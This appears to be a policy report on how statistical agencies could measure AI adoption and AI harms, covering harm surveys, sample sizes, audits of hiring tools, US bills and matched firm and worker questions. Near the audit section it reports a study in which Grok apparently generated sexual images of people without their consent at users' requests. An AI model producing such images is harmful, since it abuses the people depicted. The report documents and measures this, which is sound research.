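Surveys that ask about harm from AI have mostly not measured injury or loss. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, covering 3,513 people in Britain and Northern Ireland from a randomly recruited panel. Asked about online harms that "may have been AI-generated", 61% of respondents said they had encountered false information, 58% financial fraud or scams, 58% deepfake images or videos, and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate.

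Most of these people had probably seen something but lost nothing as a result. The 58% would include both someone who scrolled past a fake video of a politician and a woman whose former partner put her face on a pornographic one. For each type of harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI was involved.

Four British regulators, working as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), came closer to measuring the harm people had suffered. In January 2025 they asked people whether problems with the output of generative AI tools had "ever caused any harm to you or others", giving damage to health, financial loss and significant mistakes at work as examples. DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports that 11% of the 1,433 people who had noticed such problems said yes, which is about 4% of the full sample of 4,000.

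The DRCF wording would not work for an official rate. "Ever" gives no annual figure, and "you or others" could lead a nurse, a patient and a colleague to all answer yes about the same mistake by the nurse. The harms people described included students being caught using AI in work where it was forbidden. The report also seems to have swapped two groups of users. Its text says 70% had noticed no problems, but 1,433 of its 2,037 users, or 70%, had noticed some.

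Financial loss is easier to define. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) counts people as scam victims if they lost money, even if they later got it back. By that definition, 17% of American adults had fallen victim to a cyberattack or digital scam. About nine in ten had encountered one, so counting encounters instead would have given a figure about five times as high.

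Those scams did not necessarily involve AI. ABA Banking Journal's *Consumers share experiences with AI-enabled scams* (2026) describes a survey for Credit One Bank in which 7% of Americans said they had lost money to an AI-enabled scam. Compared with the 17%, this would mean that about two in five scam victims blame AI. They may be right, but someone fooled by a well-written email has no good way to tell whether AI was involved, and news about AI scams may have led them to assume it was.

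*Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports that about one in ten adults told Gallup that a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in the past year. Few had reported it to the federal government or the local police, and many of the rest thought reporting would not help them get their money back. Complaint figures for AI fraud would therefore miss most cases even if every victim could tell that AI was involved.

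The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 Americans that summer "what type of impact" they thought AI would have over the next ten years. It found that 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, and 61% expected one on children's safety online. These fears may help explain support for regulation, but they don't measure how many people AI has hurt.

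| Survey | What the answer measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Online harms encountered, possibly made with AI | 58% for scams, 58% for deepfakes |
| DRCF | Harm to anyone from faulty AI output, ever | 11% of people who had noticed problems |
| Credit One Bank, in ABA Banking Journal | Money lost to a scam that the victim attributes to AI | 7% |
| Consumer Reports | Money lost to any digital scam | 17% |
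| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Expected effect on privacy over ten years | 69% negative |

Appeals for volunteers produce fuller accounts but no rates, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from people who had been through such an episode or watched someone else go through one. Its form for second-hand accounts asks about the person's age, the chatbot and the type of harm, which would also be useful questions for an official survey.

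### How many interviews a rare harm needs

A serious harm from AI might affect one person in 200 in a year. The 95% margin of error for a survey's estimate of it is

margin = 1.96 × √(*d* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share of people harmed, *n* is the number of interviews, and *d* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and clustering inflate the variance of the estimate. With *p* at 0.5%, 10,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.5, the margin is 0.17 points. The survey would find about 50 victims and put the rate between 0.33% and 0.67%.

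A design effect of 1.5 may be slightly too low. The Annenberg survey's was 1.67, and the margin of error that Consumer Reports gives for its 4,682 interviews implies about 1.8. Either value would widen the margin only slightly, to 0.18 points.

This is precise enough to tell a rare harm from a common one, but it is poor for tracking a trend. If the agency repeated the survey a year later with 10,000 new people, the rate would have to rise by about half, to roughly 0.77%, for the change to be statistically significant. Fifty victims are also too few to divide by age, region or type of harm. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 percentage points would take about 115,000 interviews, which would mean approaching about 800,000 people at the injury pilot's response rate.

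An agency could do fewer interviews by asking about a longer period, since a three-year question would find up to three times as many victims as a one-year question. But people forget minor events and tend to remember memorable ones as more recent than they were. The crime survey therefore asks about only the past six months, and uses repeat visits so that an interviewer can ask what has happened since the last one.

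### When most of the yes answers are wrong

Interviewing more people would not correct for those who say yes by mistake. If 50 of 10,000 people have suffered the harm and just 1% of the other 9,950 wrongly say yes, the survey would record about 100 false yes answers alongside the 50 true ones. The estimated rate would be 1.5%, three times the true rate, with a published margin of error of only about 0.3 points. The same problem distorted the results of the 2017 questions on app-based work.

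False answers can also create an apparent trend. Suppose news coverage makes people more willing to blame AI, and the share of unaffected people who wrongly say yes rises from 1% to 2%. The measured rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.5% even though the number of victims hadn't changed.

Crime surveys deal with this by separating recall from classification. The opening questions are broad and include many examples, so that they catch everyone who might be a victim. Anyone who says yes then answers detailed questions about each event, including when and where it happened, what the offender did and what the victim lost. Analysts use those details to decide whether it was a crime, of what type, and whether it falls within the six months, so respondents don't need to know the legal definition of robbery.

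If similar follow-up questions removed 90% of the false answers about AI and wrongly rejected 10% of the true ones, 45 true and 10 false answers would remain. The estimated rate would be 0.55%, and fewer than one in five of the remaining cases would be false. The follow-up questions would cost little because only about 150 of the 10,000 people would be asked them. They should still be short, because many injured workers hung up on BLS.

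For fraud, the interviewer could first ask whether anyone had tricked the person out of money, and only then ask about AI. Follow-up questions would cover the date, the amount lost, how the criminal made contact and why the victim thinks AI was involved. A victim who says "The voice sounded exactly like my daughter, and she was at school" has given decent evidence of AI, but one who says only "it was very convincing" has not. Analysts could record the second case as fraud with AI's role unknown, so wrong guesses about AI would not affect the total for fraud.

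Survey estimates of abuse involving fake intimate images depend heavily on definitions. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a survey by Flynn and colleagues in which 14.1% of respondents had experienced abuse involving deepfake or digitally altered images, including 11.3% who said that someone had created one without their consent. "Digitally altered" includes ordinary photo editing, so these figures do not measure AI-generated images alone. Even for the older offence of taking intimate photographs without consent, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found only three studies, with estimates ranging from 10.7% to 33.2%.

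### Who is in a position to report

Whether to ask people or firms depends on who would know that the harm had happened.

| Harm | Who can report it | What that person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to fraud | Victim | Whether the criminal used AI |
| Fake intimate image | Victim, once aware of it | Images that never come to the victim's attention |
| Failure of a firm's own AI system | Firm | Effects on customers who don't complain |
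| Injury from a machine that AI controls | Worker and employer | The worker may not know about the AI, and the employer may not log the injury |
| Biased screening of job applicants | Neither | Nearly everything, without a comparison between groups |

Injuries are the best candidate for asking workers and employers the same questions, because both can describe the same event. A firm survey of system failures would have the same weakness as the injury survey if firms don't log failures. An agency would need to ask whether a firm keeps a log before asking how many failures it had, so that it could tell firms with no failures from firms that don't count them.

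Neither survey works for hiring. A rejected applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the software would have treated someone else differently. The employer may believe the supplier's assurance that the tool is fair, and has no reason to suspect otherwise if the people it interviews seem suitable. The news-based databases record very little of this. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database for harms in education and employment and counted eight incidents of unfairness. Only one of those it lists, involving the software company Workday, appears to concern private employers' hiring tools.

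### What audits must cover

An audit tests the system itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm. An auditor could give a hiring tool 10,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the tool passes 30% of the applications with men's names and 24% of those with women's names, 600 fewer applications pass because they have a woman's name. If the same gap held among real applicants, none of the women affected could have told a survey interviewer about it.

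To produce a statistic, the audit has to cover the tool as employers use it, because an employer's choice of cut-off score or preferred career history may be unfair even if the supplier's demonstration version is fair. The audit also has to cover the stages before and after the software. An advertisement that few older people see can put them at a disadvantage before anyone applies, and a recruiter may correct or worsen the ranking afterwards. Tests should vary more than applicants' names, including age, ethnicity and signs of disability, such as a gap in employment, and should combine these characteristics.

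Employers that volunteer for an audit are probably the ones with least to hide, so the auditor should choose employers at random. A survey of firms could supply the list to choose from by asking whether they use AI in recruitment and how many applications it handles. Multiplying the number of applications by the gap the audit finds between groups gives a rough count of people harmed. Auditors would also need to repeat the tests, since suppliers update their models and employers can quickly change their settings.

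Audits can also find victims who don't know they are victims. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which people asked the chatbot Grok for images. An automated detector flagged 2,643 in which Grok seemed to have made a sexual image of someone without their consent at a user's request. Human reviewers confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations, so 42% of the flags were wrong. As with the false positives described earlier, the remedy is to check each flagged case again.

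But the reviewers checked only the flagged conversations. If the detector missed a case in just 1% of the other 47,398, there would be another 474 cases, nearly a third more. An audit should therefore also review a random sample of the conversations its detector didn't flag. It would still count conversations rather than people, since several requests can concern the same woman. It would also miss images that people make in private, and statisticians would have to go back to asking victims about those.

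## Should statistical agencies run a paired programme?

Congress has asked US statistical agencies for better figures on AI and jobs, but none of the most detailed proposals would make firms' and workers' answers comparable. A statement that accompanied the 2026 budget "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including job losses and job creation. The statement doesn't oblige BLS to act, though some commentators call it a directive.

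Nine senators from both parties quoted the statement in a letter of 5 March (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for a CPS supplement on AI and for AI questions in a new round of the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows young Americans for decades. They also wanted JOLTS, the survey of vacancies and hiring, to record the occupations and wages of workers who join or leave an employer, and to count the hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to AI.

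### Bills and proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, goes further. Senators Kelly, Banks and Young, who had all signed the letter, introduced it on 10 June, and the Senate sent it to committee. The Census Bureau would have to ask firms in the BTOS about AI adoption and related changes in hiring, departures and vacancies, and publish the answers every quarter for ten years. The Labor and Commerce departments would publish a yearly report combining BTOS results for each industry with other federal data. The report could show jobs falling in an industry where many firms use AI, but not whether those firms were the ones losing jobs. The bill doesn't mention the CPS or require matching questions for firms and workers.

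Two other bills overlap with it. Senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 to add questions on workplace AI to federal surveys, and promoted it with Senator Hickenlooper around the time of a hearing in July 2026 (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). A House committee has approved the AWARE Act, which would have BLS compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

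The most concrete plan for surveying workers is in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would add three questions to the CPS every month, on whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. A yearly supplement would cover time saved, tasks and reasons for not using AI.

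The think tank also proposes adding occupations and hours to the wage records that nearly all employers file each quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states don't collect occupations, though Washington state has started to. A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends common standards for such records.

Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, makes eleven recommendations. They include asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year, running supplements to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey more often, adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey, and linking firms' answers about AI to their employment records.

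Both plans would collect occupations through administrative records instead of JOLTS, but they differ on whether JOLTS should cover AI. Goldschlag would ask employers how many hires and departures AI had caused. The Foundation for American Innovation would leave JOLTS unchanged, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and a longer form could lead some to stop responding. That is safer for a survey whose response rate was recently 34%. Goldschlag also expects firms' answers about AI's effects to become less useful over time, as AI gets harder to separate from the other changes they make.

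Denmark has come closest to a paired programme, because its statistical office has surveyed both firms and individuals about AI. Eurostat gives European countries a common firm questionnaire but would need a matching worker survey. Britain's Office for National Statistics plans to replace its Labour Force Survey in 2027, which would be a good opportunity to add a worker question that matches the government's survey of firms.

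### Five options

| Option | What it would show | What it would miss | Extra cost and burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on private data | Growth in spending and use | Non-customers, many free tools | Little for agencies or respondents |
| Survey firms only | What firms buy and which functions use AI | Use that managers don't see, most harm to people | Little, since the BTOS exists |
| Two independent surveys with matched questions | The size of the gap between firms and workers, and its trend | Which firms and workers disagree | A few questions on existing forms |
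| Workers sampled within sampled firms | Whether managers and staff agree about the same workplace | Workplaces where either side refuses | High, since both sides must answer |
| Existing surveys joined through records | Agreement within workplaces, and later jobs and pay | People whose employer didn't answer | Little for respondents, more for agency staff |

Two independent surveys would require few extra resources because the forms already exist. If the three CPS questions took each of 50,000 workers a minute, they would use about 830 hours of respondents' time a month, or 10,000 hours a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's BTOS form took about 20 minutes with the AI supplement and nine without it, so the supplement added about 21,000 hours across 117,000 firms.

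Sampling workers within firms would give better evidence on disagreement but would be very expensive in the United States. If 10% of firms replied, as in the BTOS, and 14% of workers did, as in the injury pilot, an agency would have to approach about 350,000 pairs to get 5,000 complete ones. The Census Bureau could choose employees from wage records, but those arrive months late, so some employees would already have left the firm.

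Joining existing surveys would avoid these contacts but produce few matches. The 117,000 firms that answered the BTOS supplement were about 2% of US employers. If 40,000 CPS respondents worked for private firms and 2% of their employers had answered, about 800 workers could be matched. That would be enough to estimate how often workers and employers agree, to within three or four percentage points, but not to compare industries.

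Linking firm surveys to employment records doesn't require matching workers and would be useful sooner. As Goldschlag proposes, it could show whether firms that use AI hire and lose people at different rates from other firms. Jarmin, who was deputy director of the Census Bureau in 2019, says in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* that the Bureau is in much better shape than in 1999, partly because it has mature records linking employers and employees.

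On this evidence, the best starting point is two independent surveys with matched questions, alongside a research project on record linkage. The surveys would measure the gap regularly, and the linked records would help explain it.

### What private data can replace

The strongest argument for relying on private data is that it showed AI spreading through businesses before the official survey did. In January 2026, Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, based on spending by Ramp's customers, and criticised official estimates that had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years.

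Ramp was partly right, but the Bureau's broader question closed only eight points of the nearly 37-point gap. Goldschlag warns that data from one company's customers can't show national rates without proper reweighting. Firms that pay for AI with another provider's card can also look like non-users in such data.

AI companies' usage logs have a different weakness because they leave out people who don't use AI. A log might show that accountants' tasks make up 3% of conversations, but not whether half of accountants use AI occasionally or a tenth use it heavily.

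Data from payroll companies, job sites and career networks can be used to study small groups that the CPS sample is too small to cover, but they don't settle how AI has affected jobs. Goldschlag counters the payroll evidence on young workers by citing two studies of job postings and career profiles, which found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because each company controls access to its data. A company can also stop publishing an index if it becomes unprofitable.

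Private data would be more useful inside a statistical agency. Goldschlag suggests that AI companies share lists of their business customers under the same confidentiality rules as survey answers. The Census Bureau could match those lists to its register of employers, as it already does with patents. Because the register includes firms that don't buy AI, the Bureau could calculate what share of all firms pay for it, but only if every large seller shared its list.

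### Objections

Surveys are slow compared with the pace of AI development. The White House budget office approved the latest BTOS supplement, subject to final wording, on 29 May 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The Bureau collected answers from November to February and released the data on 7 May 2026, more than 11 months after the approval. The Annual Business Survey is slower. Results from its 2023 round, which covered AI use in 2020–22, came out in autumn 2024.

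But most of that delay comes from introducing new questions. The Bureau publishes answers to its existing BTOS question every two weeks, less than a month after collecting them. An agency could therefore keep a few core questions constant and change the rest of the AI section as the technology changes. Private data could cover the first months of a new development while the agency tests new questions.

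Funding is a harder problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are undermining BLS's ability to provide reliable information. In April 2026 Senator Mark Kelly led a group of colleagues in asking appropriators to fund BLS's work on AI, according to his office's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*. The AI DATA Act authorises "such sums as may be necessary", but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

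The matched questions do not necessarily require a new survey, and linking records fits the direction the Census Bureau has already chosen. Its *Census FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes a move from relying mainly on surveys to combining them with administrative and other digital data. But if BLS had to choose between AI questions and the CPS's response rate, it should protect the response rate, because low response would damage both the unemployment rate and any AI figures from the same survey.

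Extra questions might also put people off replying, and the CPS is a good place to measure how many. The Census Bureau (2026) announced in October that it would present updates on modernising the survey. If Congress funds the agencies' proposed parallel survey, the agencies could ask a random half of its households about AI and compare how many in each half stay in the survey. This would not put the official unemployment rate at risk.

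Political pressure is the hardest objection to answer, because it can change what surveys ask. After an executive order targeting gender identity, the Census Bureau took steps to remove questions on gender identity from at least three surveys, including the crime victimisation survey. Robert Santos, who had just resigned as the Bureau's director, described this in NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights*. The "super intelligence" order of September 2026 led to a change in the BTOS question within three weeks.

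That order could also lead the two halves of a paired programme to use different terms. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI", although Trump has called anyone who doesn't use the new term "the enemy". If the Census Bureau asked firms about "SI" while BLS asked workers about "AI", nobody could tell how much of any difference between their answers came from the wording.

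A law could protect the programme's existence. Kelly (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*, notes that some important surveys lack express legal authorisation, which makes them vulnerable. The bill would require AI questions in the BTOS for ten years but leave their wording to the Census Bureau. If the Bureau changed the wording, university researchers could still ask the original questions.

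### Incidents and the promise of confidentiality

Statistical agencies should not be the main place where companies report AI incidents, because the agencies promise to use answers only for statistics. If a firm told the Census Bureau that its hiring software had wrongly rejected thousands of people, the Bureau would have a more accurate count but could not pass the case to a regulator, so the rejected applicants would get no help.

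A sample survey would also miss most serious incidents. If 50 US firms had a major AI failure during one 12-week BTOS cycle, and 2% of firms replied, the survey would reach one of them on average. That firm might not mention the failure even if promised confidentiality, particularly if its lawyers expected a legal claim. A regulator can require every company to report and can investigate those that don't.

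Some proposals blur this separation. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill described by the law firm Jackson Lewis (2025), would make companies disclose AI's effects on their jobs. The Labor Department could collect the disclosures through existing Labor or Census surveys. If the Census Bureau ran the survey, it would have to share the AI data with the Labor Department every quarter, and BLS would have to publish the underlying data as well as summaries.

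Sharing totals would be fine. But if the underlying data identified companies, the same form would be both a confidential survey and a public disclosure, and managers could reasonably start treating every answer on it as public. Congress could avoid this by having a different office collect the disclosures on a separate form.

Regulators can safely give information to statisticians, however. An agency could take incident reports from several regulators, remove duplicates, and publish totals alongside its own estimates of how many people use the systems involved. The regulators would keep the named cases, and the agency would never give them survey answers.

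### A minimum design

The surveys already define generative AI in mostly the same way. The BTOS supplement, the academic worker survey and the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal all describe it as AI that creates text, images and other material in response to prompts, and all name products such as ChatGPT. The agencies could adopt a single one-sentence definition and a single list of products. The list would also make the question depend less on whether the government calls the technology AI or SI.

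The two surveys also need the same reference period. The BTOS covers two weeks, while the think tank's monthly CPS question covers the past month. The question in the think tank's yearly supplement, "Do you use generative AI for your job?", has no reference period, so the monthly and yearly questions could produce different rates. Two weeks is the best choice because the BTOS could then keep its current period and avoid another series break.

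Three questions would be enough to start with.

| Question to a manager | Question to an employee |
|---|---|
| In the last two weeks, did anyone at this business use generative AI for their work? | In the last two weeks, did you use generative AI for your work? |
| In the last two weeks, did this business use generative AI in any of its functions? | In the last two weeks, did your employer use generative AI in any of its functions? |
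| Does this business provide or pay for generative AI tools for its staff? | Does your employer provide or pay for generative AI tools for its staff? |

The second and third questions directly test the accuracy of the answers, because workers and firms describe the same employer. If everyone answered correctly, the share of workers who said yes would match the employment-weighted share of firms that did. A gap would suggest ignorance or bias among workers or firms, and the "don't know" answers would help show which.

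Everyone should answer all three questions, including people and firms that don't use AI. In its monthly questions, the think tank would ask only AI users whether their employer provides AI tools. Analysts then couldn't estimate how many workers have access to AI but don't use it, and they need that estimate to link the two surveys.

The agencies should publish that bridge with every release. The table below uses the late-2025 figures and the earlier assumption that 60% of workers at AI-using firms use AI themselves.

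| Step from the firm rate to the person rate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18 |
| Plus the effect of weighting firms by employment | 14 |
| Less workers at those firms who don't use AI | −13 |
| Plus workers who use AI at firms that report none | 22 |
| Workers who use AI | 41 |

The last addition is suspiciously large because it also includes the effects of every difference in definition, coverage and response. Matched questions would remove some of those differences, and the agencies could report civil servants and the self-employed separately. A bridge would also prevent the common mistake of presenting a share of workers as a share of businesses. Even Goldschlag makes this mistake in a chart of the "percent of businesses using AI", where estimates for 2025 run from 9% to 78% but the 78% is a share of workers.

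The bridge should be national, perhaps with a breakdown by broad industry. Goldschlag found that the Bureau already withholds about 28% of the state figures in the BTOS to protect confidentiality, so matched state estimates would have even more gaps.

The programme also needs a rule for changing its question wording. The Bureau began using its broader AI question on 17 November 2025 but didn't announce the change until 3 December, according to Willison. Under a better rule, both agencies would announce a change and run the old and new wordings side by side for a full 12-week cycle before switching on the same date. If an order banned a term, they would change only that term. Dickey notes that the September order left legal definitions as they were, so the agencies could also keep the definition behind the question.

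Agencies should at first ask individuals, not firms, about harm. The crime victimisation survey suits questions about fraud and fake images, because its interviewers already separate what happened from how the law classifies it. Firms asked to count their own AI incidents would probably undercount them, as employers do in the injury survey. The injury survey could still ask employers whether an AI-controlled machine was involved in the injuries they report.

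### What remains disputed

Economists and advocates disagree about several of these choices, and evidence could settle only some of them.

- **Generative AI or all AI.** Generative AI is easier for people to recognise, but a narrow question misses software that forecasts demand or screens job applicants. Firms could answer an additional question about other AI, though workers would often not know about it.
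- **The CPS or the household pulse survey.** The CPS has a far higher response rate and records employment and pay, but it has little room for new questions. A yearly CPS supplement, with the pulse survey in between, would be a reasonable compromise.
- **Causes or facts.** The senators and Goldschlag want employers to count the hires and layoffs that AI caused. Dates of adoption linked to payroll records would be more reliable but would take longer to give an answer.
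- **Who answers for the firm.** Researchers disagree about whether senior executives report AI use more accurately than whoever opens the Census Bureau's letter. The Bureau could address a random half of its invitations to the owner or head of technology, then check both groups' answers against what their employees report.
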